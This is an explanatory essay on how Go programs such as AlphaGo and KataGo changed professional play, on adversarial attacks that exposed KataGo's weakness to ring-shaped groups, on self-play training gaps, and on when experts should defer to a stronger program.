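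Professionals abandoned many of the corner sequences that follow. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and tracked how often professionals played each one between 2003 and 2021. The five most common patterns of the earlier years quickly became obsolete once players had access to a strong program. Four of the five most common patterns afterwards had been rare before, and the frequency of the most common one rose from practically 0% to 18.7%.

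Some people who follow computer Go argue that programs have mostly confirmed human strategy, and this is true of the concepts, the preference for corners and a large share of individual moves. It is only partly true of the 3–3 invasion, where the moves survived but the advice on timing did not. It is false of the specific corner patterns that professionals played most, which were the part of the tradition that experts had written down most exactly and tested most often.

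But professionals can abandon a sequence without anyone having refuted it. If a program estimates that a joseki leaves one side slightly behind, they have good reason to switch, even though the loss may be too small to decide a game and the estimate could be wrong. Players have also dropped moves on authority before. Beheim gives the example of a reply at the eighth move that became popular in the late 1980s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen criticized it as poor, and it vanished from professional play. He may have been right, but its disappearance is as much evidence of his prestige as of the move's quality. Programs now have that prestige, and a much better record.

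### How professional play changed

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol astonished commentators. After the match, Lee said he wondered whether the moves he had known were the right ones. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so other professionals could not study the question themselves until February 2017, when a strong program called Leela became publicly available.

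Shin and colleagues measured what happened to the quality of play. For each of 5.8 million moves, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position, and then compared its estimated chance of winning after its own choice, w*, with the chance after the human's move, w, both in percent:

quality = 100 − (w* − w)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the human's move scores 97. By this measure, professionals improved very little between 1950 and 2016 and then improved sharply.

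Shin and colleagues also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in their records. This move should come later as records accumulate, and for decades it did. After 2016, players began to leave known sequences earlier.

The two changes are connected. Before the programs, the novel move in a game scored 0.61 points lower on average than other moves. Afterwards, other moves had gained 0.60 points and novel moves 1.11, which reduced the gap to about 0.09. Novel moves were still slightly worse than other moves, so the paper's title is a little too strong. The programs may have improved play by encouraging novelty, but the results are equally consistent with players improving for other reasons and applying their better judgement in unfamiliar positions.

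Professionals surely memorised some of the programs' moves, but memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. When Shin and colleagues removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining 60% still showed improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have left all recorded sequences by that point. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices. Finally, they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated just before the programs' arrival, so that a move copied from such a game would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

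Experts' first ten moves seem to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then got worse again. Shin and colleagues suggest that experts may have found better openings, failed to see their full value and gone back to the old ones.

In *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed 749,190 moves from before and after the release of the first public program. They also found that human play improved after the release, especially early in the game.

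The improvement came with a loss of variety. In *The dual edges of AI*, the four most common corner patterns had together made up between 8% and 13% of the total for about 15 years. Their share then rose to 37%. Choi and colleagues also calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use for the concentration of markets. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = Σ_i s_i²

where s_i is the share of pattern i. If n patterns are equally common, H is 1/n. The index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, so professional play went from being as varied as 200 equally common patterns to being as varied as 20.

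This is compatible with the finding that players left known sequences sooner, because Shin and colleagues follow the order of moves over the whole board, while Choi and colleagues look at one corner. Players can use the same few corner patterns in new combinations. Timing also matters, since a pattern that was new in 2017 may have been standard by 2019.

The strongest players converged most. By 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because a program shows which move is better but not why, so only a very good player can work out the reason and find the right continuation. In chess, researchers have since tried to extract the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves and teach them to grandmasters. Go professionals also spend less time on the corner patterns than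 they used to and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare at home.

The study has no comparison group of players without access to programs, so it relies on timing. In Beheim's data, the recent fall in opening diversity coincided with a change in who plays whom, from many small circles of players to a few large ones, which may have been another influence. Players who all meet each other would probably share ideas faster, with or without a program. This could explain a gradual decline in diversity, but it probably doesn't explain why the share of four patterns tripled just after the first strong program came out.

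Some professionals regret the change. Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports that many players say the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to a program's suggestions, and quotes Lee's view that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art. These are impressions, and matching a program's moves is a poor measure of copying, because players often chose the same moves as KataGo before it existed. But the figures on corner patterns support the complaint.

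### More fighting, and an early start

Outside the opening, the clearest evidence comes from *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026), which measures how much of the board players leave unsettled. The researchers treat each position as a network of groups and contested areas. To find out how strongly two of these depend on each other, they add a stone at a random empty point and see how KataGo's forecast of who will own each area changes. Areas get a strong link if they are close together and their forecasts shift together. The researchers call the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links "tension". It is high when many parts of the board depend on each other, so that one move can affect several fights at once.

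They applied this to professional games from 1980 to 2026, about 150 for each four-year period, and added up the average tension over the first 200 moves. The total was roughly flat until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since settled above its earlier level. More now remains undecided for longer in professional games, and their tension is close to that of games played by strong programs.

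This is not just a by-product of better play, because among human players of different ranks, tension falls as skill rises. Beginners get into crowded local fights that stronger players avoid. Professionals did not pick up simple habits from the engines either. Programs in computer tournaments tend to play further from the previous move and closer to the edge, but after 2016 professionals played slightly closer to the previous move and further from the edge. They learned to coordinate several fights better, though not perfectly. Their error rate in balanced positions still climbs as the number of fights grows, while the engines' error rate stays low.

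The early start is a problem for the paper's title. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise coincides with early MCTS programs such as Crazy Stone, but leading professionals could still give those programs a handicap and had little reason to learn from them. Something else probably started the trend, possibly online play. Beheim links both the internet and AI to the faster turnover of openings in recent decades. The peak after 2016 is still consistent with influence from AlphaGo and its successors, which seem to have accelerated a change that was already under way.

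### What it costs to grade people by a program

Several of these findings rest on a program's opinion of human moves, and others do not.

| Finding | Basis | Needs a program's evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves improved after 2016 | KataGo's win rates | Yes |
| Players left known sequences sooner | Records of human games | No |
| A few corner patterns took over | Records of human games | No |
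| The new patterns are fairer to both sides | A program's win rates | Yes |
| The first two moves changed little | Records of human games | No |
| More of the board stays unsettled | KataGo's ownership forecasts | Yes |

How Go professionals played is well established, but the claim that their play improved relies on evaluations by the kind of program they were learning from. This circularity weakens the evidence for improvement.

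Shin and colleagues use KataGo both to choose the best move and to score the human move against it. If a human finds a better move than KataGo's but KataGo underrates it, the move counts as a mistake. The measure therefore cannot detect cases in which people knew better, or show that there are none. The same problem affects any claim that programs refuted an old joseki, because such claims usually rest on a program's estimate that one side is slightly behind.

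It is also hard to tell from this measure whether professionals are playing better or just sharing a program's preferences. Professionals who train with a program may absorb its mistakes along with its insights, and another program with the same mistakes would rate their play more highly. The tests for memorisation show that players do more than repeat the program's moves, but they don't remove this worry, because KataGo still grades every move that remains.

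KataGo's win rates are estimates for games continued at KataGo's level. A move that is best for a player who will handle the following fight perfectly may be wrong for a professional with a minute left on the clock. Some old joseki may therefore have been good advice for humans, even if they lose a fraction of a point in games between programs.

The programs' evaluations have some outside support, which limits how much this should lower our confidence in them. Programs of this kind beat every professional in even games, so their judgement must be good on the whole. Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaGo Zero's network, trained only on its own games, estimated the winner from positions in professional games more accurately than the network trained on human games. Its error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the other network, on a scale where always guessing 50% gives 0.25. This result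 supports a trend averaged over millions of moves, such as the one Shin and colleagues found, much more than it supports a verdict on a single joseki that depends on a difference of half a percentage point.

Checking KataGo against a second program helps only a little. Cerioli and colleagues compared its ownership forecasts in 50 positions with those of Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, and found correlations mostly between 0.70 and 0.98. Their result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of KataGo. But both programs learned through self-play with similar methods, so they could misjudge the same positions, just as a community of experts can share the same errors.

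The results of human games can't show whether professionals have improved either, because professionals mostly play each other. If they all improve equally, their results look the same as before. An independent check would need a fixed opponent, such as one version of a program that professionals play at the same handicap over many years. A rising score would then show improvement without anyone having to judge a move. The two-stone games between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo in 2026 could be the start of such a record, but it would have no games by professionals from before 2016 for comparison.

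## Degrees of being better than humans

AlphaGo Zero and its successors are superhuman in the sense that they reliably beat the best human players under ordinary conditions. Strong Go programs still make mistakes, though, and people have pointed out some of these mistakes and found ways to beat the programs. Claims that nobody could beat a program, that nobody could point out its mistakes, or that it makes none therefore need evidence beyond its usual wins.

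### Four grades

A program is superhuman if it wins more often than the best humans. It is robust if it also still plays well against an opponent who is looking for its weaknesses. It is efficient relative to humans if it makes no error, judged by its own goals, that a human could systematically predict. It plays perfectly if it chooses an optimal move in every legal position, as an exact solver would.

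Robustness has to be defined against opponents with limited resources, because any imperfect player can lose to a good enough one. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) measures it by the least computing power needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games. For a share of one half, this is at most the computing power used to train the program itself, since a copy of the program would win half the time. A program is therefore fragile if it regularly loses to an opponent trained with a small fraction of that computing power.

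A superhuman program need not be robust, because opponents in ordinary matches play moves they think are good and rarely look for bugs. A robust program need not be efficient either, because it can make predictable errors that opponents can't use to win regularly. For example, a program far ahead in a game might always play a move that lowers its chance of winning from 99% to 98%. Chess programs come close to this. Players know that the programs can misjudge a fortress, a closed position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely, but this doesn't let players beat them.

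An efficient program can still play imperfectly, because its errors may be too subtle for any human to predict. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew most of their games, but each won some. Two perfect players would get the same result every time they played with the same colours, so at least one of these programs made mistakes, even though both were far stronger than any human.

### Lee Sedol's win in game 4

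AlphaGo won the first three games of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol and lost the fourth. Yudkowsky (2016) wrote most of his analysis in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* after the second game and posted it during the third. Professionals had thought that the early games were close and that AlphaGo was making mistakes, but he suggested that they were misreading the board. AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it doesn't need to build a lead that people can see, and a position that looks even may already be nearly won. He took AlphaGo to be efficient relative to humans, meaning that it might not play perfectly but human professionals couldn't detect where it fell short.

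After AlphaGo lost game 4, he added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated the article. AlphaGo had played strangely as it lost, and he now thought the games might have looked close because of a quirk of Monte Carlo search. He now described AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its odd-looking moves were too good for people to understand, but a few really were bad.

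Yudkowsky proposed the term "Kasparov Window" for machine play that is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a human to understand, exploit and sometimes beat. The name presumably refers to Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. Yudkowsky thought this window might be wider than he had assumed, but held that chess programs had left it years earlier.

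The score alone would not have justified the correction. A player who wins 95% of games against some opponent will still lose at least one game of a five-game match about 23% of the time. The better evidence was that AlphaGo lost by playing moves that people could see were bad. But Lee lost the fifth game, so he had not found a repeatable method. AlphaGo Master's later unbroken run against professionals made it look as if the period when people could still beat the best programs had ended in Go as well.

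### An attacker trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested KataGo's robustness by training a program solely to beat it. The program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could submit any position to KataGo's network and get the output, as anyone who can run a copy of KataGo can, but it had no access to the network's internal parameters. KataGo did not learn from these games.

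The method adapts the training loop of AlphaGo Zero. The attacker plays against KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own moves. When it looks ahead, it uses its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker that lost every game to KataGo at full strength would learn very little, so the researchers started it against an early version, moved it on to later versions once it was winning often enough, and then gradually gave KataGo more search.

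The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner, placed a few stones inside KataGo's much larger area and passed. KataGo then passed too, ending the game. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, but the computer rules left them on the board, so the space around them did not count as KataGo's. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, acknowledge that some Go players doubted whether this was a real exploit. KataGo had trained under these rules, so passing was an error by its training objective, but it was easy to fix. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

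Training a new attacker against the patched KataGo revealed a more serious weakness, the "cyclic" attack. KataGo builds a large closed ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and the attacker surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, which is easy for an amateur to see, but its network evaluates the ring as safe. For most of the game, the network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

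The attacker won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo played without search. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but it still lost 95.7% of 1,052 games to the attacker. More search helped, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million simulations per move and 72% of 50 when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker used 600 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

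This attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. No set of three Elo ratings can represent this cycle, so the result is very different from a stronger program replacing a weaker one.

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the attack by studying the program's games. Without computer help during play, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran on KGS. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used the attack against several strong programs.

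These wins show that efficiency relative to humans depends on what humans know, so a program may seem efficient only because nobody has found its errors yet. KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and amateurs studied with it, but apparently nobody exploited the ring before 2022. Until then, no human could have predicted the error, but an amateur could produce it on demand after reading the attacker's games.

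Tseng and colleagues define a related standard that depends less on what people have already discovered. In their test, an observer who knows everything hands some of a program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is "human-robust" if there are no decisions that the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally make substantially better. KataGo failed this standard before 2022 as well, because an amateur handed the right position would have captured the group inside the ring.

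### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning against new versions. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against those versions, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move.

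Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. The first was Wu's addition of more such positions, which they tested by attacking KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, whose layers combine information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the weakness came from processing the board too locally, the transformer might have avoided it.

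| Defended program | Simulations per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

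The last figure is high because the transformer had little training and the attacker started from an earlier attacker. Training the attacker further against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer.

All the attackers in the table use some version of the ring. Another attacker uses an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. That attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

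The defences helped, but each mostly covered the forms of the attack that the program had already met. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker, and the May 2024 network was harder to beat than the original. Defending against a known attack also takes little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 days on one graphics processor, while training the attackers took 5,114. But to a human player, the rings that beat the defended programs are much the same as the old ones, so someone who can beat one of these programs can beat them all. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations per move on his third attempt with the larger ring.

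The transformer results rule out the convolutional network as the sole cause of the vulnerability. In one position that Black is winning on an 11 by 11 board, the transformer program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% at 512 simulations. Changing one stone so that the ring no longer closed reduced this to 1.7%. During training, both the transformer and a small convolutional network trained for comparison became stronger players but also more vulnerable to the original attacker.

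Ju, Wu and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024, revised 2025) by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. From 24 openings in which a ring had already formed, the original attacker won 70.4% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. But the attacker had not trained against the mixed network, and earlier defences also looked good until they faced a new attacker. Newer versions of KataGo may be more robust than the one from May 2024, but none of these experiments shows a Go program withstanding a sustained effort to train an attacker specifically against it.

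The results have changed how some of the people involved use the word "superhuman". Adam Gleave, who led the research, says in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that his team now prefers "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

### Strong play and perfect play

Nobody can check a program's moves against perfect play on a full-size Go board. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, made this comparison in two simpler games, for which a solver can compute the best moves exactly. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a vertical grid of six rows and seven columns and try to line up four of their own. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the poisoned square in the top left corner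 loses.

The Chomp solver gives each position s a Grundy number, which is the smallest non-negative whole number that does not belong to any position reachable in one move:

g(s) = mex{ g(s′) : s′ is reachable from s in one move }

Here mex stands for "minimum excluded value". If g(s) is 0, the player to move loses against correct play. From any other position, an optimal move leaves the opponent in a position with Grundy number 0.

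Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style programs by self-play and compared their moves with the solver's. They also trained versions with an extra loss term that rewarded the network for matching the solver's moves. The table gives results for 60 self-play games of each kind and for a small sample of positions reached by random moves.

| Game and training | Optimal moves in self-play games | Games without a mistake | Optimal moves in random positions |
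|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, self-play only | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four, with solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9×10, self-play only | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10, with solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11, self-play only | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11, with solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

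Without the solver's help, the programs never played a whole game without a mistake. On both rectangular Chomp boards, their first move was wrong every time. But on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards, the self-play program matched the solver on every turn from which it could force a win. The first player can win on a square board by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other line. Nobody knows such a simple rule for the rectangular boards in the experiment.

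The Connect Four figures probably overstate how often the program threw away a win or a draw. The solver gives higher scores to faster wins and slower losses, so a move that wins more slowly than necessary appears to count as a mistake. But some errors were serious, because the solver's evaluation of the sample game changed repeatedly between a win, a draw and a loss.

The experiment compares programs with solvers, not with people, so it doesn't establish that these programs were superhuman. They are also not DeepMind's AlphaZero, and longer training might have removed some of the errors. But the results show that a program can improve a great deal through search and self-play and still settle into play that is far from perfect, even in a game much smaller than Go.

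### Why self-play leaves gaps

Training reduces the network's average loss over the positions in its training data. If d(s) is the share of the data that consists of positions of kind s, and ℓ(s) is the network's average loss on them, then training reduces

L = Σ_s d(s) · ℓ(s)

In AlphaGo Zero's loss function, the largest possible squared value error is 4, which occurs when the network is certain of a win and the player loses. If one kind of position makes up one in a million of the training positions, misjudging it completely adds at most 0.000004 to the average squared error. Training therefore does very little to correct the mistake, which hardly affects the program's record in ordinary games.

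In self-play, the training data comes from the program's own games, so the program's play determines which positions are common. When two copies of KataGo play each other, both rate the ring as safe. The side that could surround it therefore has little reason to try, and the other side never suffers the loss that would correct its rating. Random noise in self-play produces occasional odd moves, but the attack takes a long series of moves that bring no benefit until the end. A human opponent who judged the ring differently might have tried it, but a copy of the program makes the same error. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training runs have no such guarantee.

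A program can play complete games without a mistake and still choose wrong moves in other legal positions. The 10 by 11 Chomp program trained with the solver's moves made no mistakes in 60 complete games but chose wrong moves in 6 of 35 random positions. The sample is small, and the 9 by 10 program showed the opposite pattern. Kong and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a program gets too little training on important positions deep in the game if every self-play game starts from the opening position.

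Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of KataGo's weakness. Ju and colleagues trained their 19 by 19 networks on a million games between strong human players instead of self-play, and the purely convolutional one still lost most games that began with a ring. Such rings are rare in human games too, so the common cause may be a lack of relevant examples in the training games.

A lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because the defended versions of KataGo trained on many rings and still failed when the shape changed slightly. A human who understands why one ring is in danger can apply the same reasoning to a ring of any size. The networks seem to have learned to recognise particular shapes without learning the general rule.

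### Whether unusual play counts

But these attacks arguably have little to do with being good at Go. The ring rarely occurs in human games, and the programs that aim for it lose to amateurs. Learning it didn't make Pelrine a stronger player in ordinary games. Shin Jin-seo still took two handicap stones against KataGo in 2026.

This reply successfully defends the claim that KataGo is superhuman, because that claim concerns ordinary conditions. It does not defend the claims that KataGo is robust or efficient. The attackers use legal moves, and their wins count like any others. What counts as ordinary also depends on what players know. If professionals began to use the ring whenever they played a program, it would be an ordinary opening plan, and programs that couldn't handle it would lose matches.

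Gaps of this kind also appear in conventional play. Tseng and colleagues arranged three games between their transformer program and professionals, and the program won two. It lost the other to Ryan Li, who chose the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult joseki, and gained a large early advantage when the program misplayed it. The program was only about as strong as a top professional, so the loss was not surprising, but it lost to a sequence that human experts had studied in detail and that self-play had largely missed. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until its developers added positions from the joseki to its training by hand. About 14% of KataGo's self-play games now start from positions that it would rarely reach on its own.

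## When an expert and a stronger program disagree

Professionals who disagreed with Go programs have usually ended up changing their minds. In a few cases, though, people could see that the program was wrong, as when KataGo rates some ring-shaped groups of stones as safe even though they can be captured. An expert who objects to a stronger program's move has to judge which kind of case it is, often before the result is known. The most famous disagreement was over one move that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol.

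### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game of the match, on 10 March 2016. With move 36, Lee placed a stone on the fourth line on the right side of the board. AlphaGo replied on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's stone and closer to the centre. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, so the opponent gets territory along the side and the attacker gets influence in the centre. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers, as saying that players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. A shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent build territory along the fourth, which is conventionally thought too much to give away.

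Michael Redmond, a professional commenting on the game in English, first took the move for a transmission error, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*. Other players suspected that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, wrote down "Here?!", as *Learning to Play* recounts. Lee, who had left the room to smoke, came back, stared blankly at the board and took unusually long to reply. Lucas Baker, who was explaining the game to colleagues in DeepMind's London office, stopped talking when he saw the move. Marc Lanctot, a researcher who was there, told Dharna and colleagues that they spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

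Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, offered an explanation the same day. At move 15, AlphaGo had played a forcing move that players usually save until much later. According to Kierulf, move 29 and the shoulder hit made that early move work, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in the area. Lee resigned after 211 moves. The American Go E-Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo had rated its chances of winning as high from about the middle of the game, when the professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead. According to the Future of Life Institute, he also warned that the program's estimate is not always correct.

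Google put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000, a figure that Google Arts & Culture traces to AlphaGo's calculations. The figure measures how unusual the move is among human players, not how good it is. Google gives the same figure for Lee's best move in the fourth game, which Lee won. Many terrible moves would have a probability as low, because strong players never consider most legal moves.

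The version of AlphaGo that played Lee had learned from human games. Its search started from human-like preferences, which it could override if other moves led to better outcomes, according to a University of Toronto article. We can roughly estimate how much searching this takes from AlphaGo Zero's bonus formula, although the earlier version used different settings. Suppose a move has a prior of 1 in 10,000, c_puct is 1, and an untried move counts as having a value of zero. If all the familiar moves also average zero, meaning even chances, the search first tries the unusual move after about 10,000 simulations. If they average 0.1, a 55% chance of winning, it takes about a million.

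Fan Hui later examined the match data at DeepMind and found that AlphaGo had not been considering move 37 a few moves earlier. Its search found the move only after Lee had played move 36. To prefer that move, AlphaGo also needed good estimates of the positions that would follow, which it had learned to make through self-play. Move 37 therefore shows that search and self-play can take a program beyond the human examples it learned from, but not that it could have learned without them.

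The move's reputation has kept growing. Silver said it made a pattern in the middle of the board that eventually won the game. Google DeepMind later described it as "pivotal and creative". In its tenth-anniversary post, Google DeepMind (2026) used "Move 37 moment" as a general label, applying it to a new way of multiplying matrices that its coding agent AlphaEvolve found.

Modern engines rate move 37 as a good move, but their analysis gives less reason to think it decided the game. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. A recent KataGo network gives it a probability of about 25% before any search, so a move that was almost unthinkable for humans is a natural candidate for a program trained by self-play. But KataGo's estimate of who is winning hardly changes when AlphaGo plays it, Lee's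 reply was also good, and Black had other moves of about the same value. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) compares the estimated lead after move 37 with the lead after each of KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives. Yoo Changhyuk, a professional quoted in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made in overtime, after the endgame had begun.

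The people who suspected a mistake were wrong about move 37. The popular story that it won the game is probably wrong too.

### The argument for deferring

In his 2016 article, Yudkowsky drew a general rule from games like this one. If you think the best move is X and AlphaGo plays Y, you should conclude that X was worse than you thought or that Y was better. You should not conclude that AlphaGo made an inferior move. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

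1. The program chooses moves for their chance of winning, and the expert judges them by the same measure.
2. The program's move is at least as likely to win as the best move the expert can think of.
3. The expert believes that X is more likely to win than the program's move, Y.
4. Therefore the expert has overrated X, underrated Y, or both.

The conclusion follows by simple arithmetic. Let w(X) and w(Y) be the true chances of winning and e(X) and e(Y) the expert's estimates. Then

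[e(X) − w(X)] + [w(Y) − e(Y)] = [e(X) − e(Y)] + [w(Y) − w(X)]

The left side is the amount by which the expert overrated X plus the amount by which the expert underrated Y. On the right, the first bracket is positive by premise 3, and the second is at least zero by premise 2. So if the expert gives X a 60% chance and Y a 50% chance, the two errors add up to at least ten percentage points.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which describes instrumental efficiency. Yudkowsky defines this property in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on the online encyclopedia Arbital. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you in a domain if its strategy always achieves at least as much, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. An agent has the companion property, epistemic efficiency, relative to you if you cannot predict in which direction its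 estimates will be wrong.

Neither property requires perfection, as stock prices show. Prices of heavily traded shares sometimes turn out to be badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move. If an uncle boasts that he made a lot of money predicting General Motors' share price, we suspect luck, however good his story sounds. Yudkowsky thinks we should be just as suspicious of someone who claims to see AlphaGo's mistakes, even if their arguments look reasonable.

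But the comparison leaves out why market errors are hard to find. An investor who spots a mispriced share can profit by trading on it, and the trading helps to remove the error. Arbital points out that a company, by contrast, can keep making a mistake for years while many investors know about it, because they can't profit by correcting it. Its share price may jump when it finally fires the chief executive. A Go program in self-play is more like the company than the share price. Until Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, few people had much reason to look for the kind of position in which KataGo failed.

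Yudkowsky also gives a way to recognise efficiency. People used to explain the moves of early chess programs in psychological terms, for example by noting that a program tended to move its queen a lot. As the programs improved, these explanations stopped helping anyone predict the next move, and the only explanation left was that the move led to a win. A program is not efficient if someone can predict a systematic difference between its choice and the winning choice. KataGo fails this test because a psychological explanation, "It thinks closed rings are safe", predicts its errors very well.

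### Seeing a move without seeing why it works

An expert can fail to anticipate a move simply because the program examined more possibilities. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from strong cognitive uncontainability, in which people who see the exact move still can't tell why it works, because they lack the knowledge to predict its consequences.

His example is someone in the eleventh century looking for ways to cool a house. Running water through the house so that it evaporates might seem promising, because sweat cools the skin, but a diagram of an air conditioner would look like nonsense. Even with unlimited time to consider every possible diagram, this person would reject the right one, because understanding it requires knowing how pressure and heat are related.

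Move 37 is a mild case of such disagreement, because experts could learn the knowledge they lacked. Strong players couldn't tell at first what the move would do, but Kierulf had an explanation within a day, and Fan Hui came to describe it as casting "an invisible net across the board". Some of this understanding may be hindsight, since it is easier to find reasons for a move after it has worked. Still, professionals now play similar shoulder hits themselves.

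Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, describe another game in which AlphaGo put six stones along the second line. Players have a saying that the second line brings only defeat, and these six stones secured just four points of territory while strengthening White's position. But they also kept White's groups apart, which let AlphaGo wear down White's influence and win. Similarly, the poker program Libratus beat leading professionals in 2017, partly by betting far more than was already in the pot. Dharna and colleagues quote Noam Brown, who led its development, as saying that top players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players. In both cases, experts had concluded that a move was bad because they had seen weak players misuse it.

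This explains why experts object to good moves, and it weakens the inference from "I can't see the point" to "there is no point", but it doesn't show that a puzzling move is good. People who can't follow a move's consequences may not be able to tell a brilliant move from a bug, and AlphaGo played both against Lee.

### Two versions of the rule

Yudkowsky's two statements of the rule are inconsistent about chess. In a note he added to the 2016 article, he writes that everything he said about instrumental efficiency applies to chess programs "without amendment", because they had played for years without flaws that a human could see unaided. He says that if even the smartest human claims to see one, we can laugh at the suggestion.

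On the Arbital page, he writes that even modern chess programs aren't so advanced that every apparent mistake "must therefore be secretly clever", and that we don't dismiss out of hand the idea that a human has found a better move. Efficient agents are unknown outside very limited domains, such as tic-tac-toe. But he says that anyone who isn't an international grandmaster with hours to think should treat a modern chess program as efficient relative to them, and assume that it won't make any mistake they can understand as a mistake.

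The 2016 article and the Arbital page can be partly reconciled, because a flaw that takes a grandmaster several hours to find is not one that anybody sees at a glance. But the article says that even the best player should assume the program is right, while the Arbital page allows that the player may sometimes be right.

The evidence favours the Arbital version. Strong chess players can predict some of the programs' errors, such as misjudging fortresses. In Go, *Analyzing KataGo* tested the program on endgame positions that an exact solver could work out. KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against the solver. This shows that a very strong program still makes errors, but not that a person would have noticed them.

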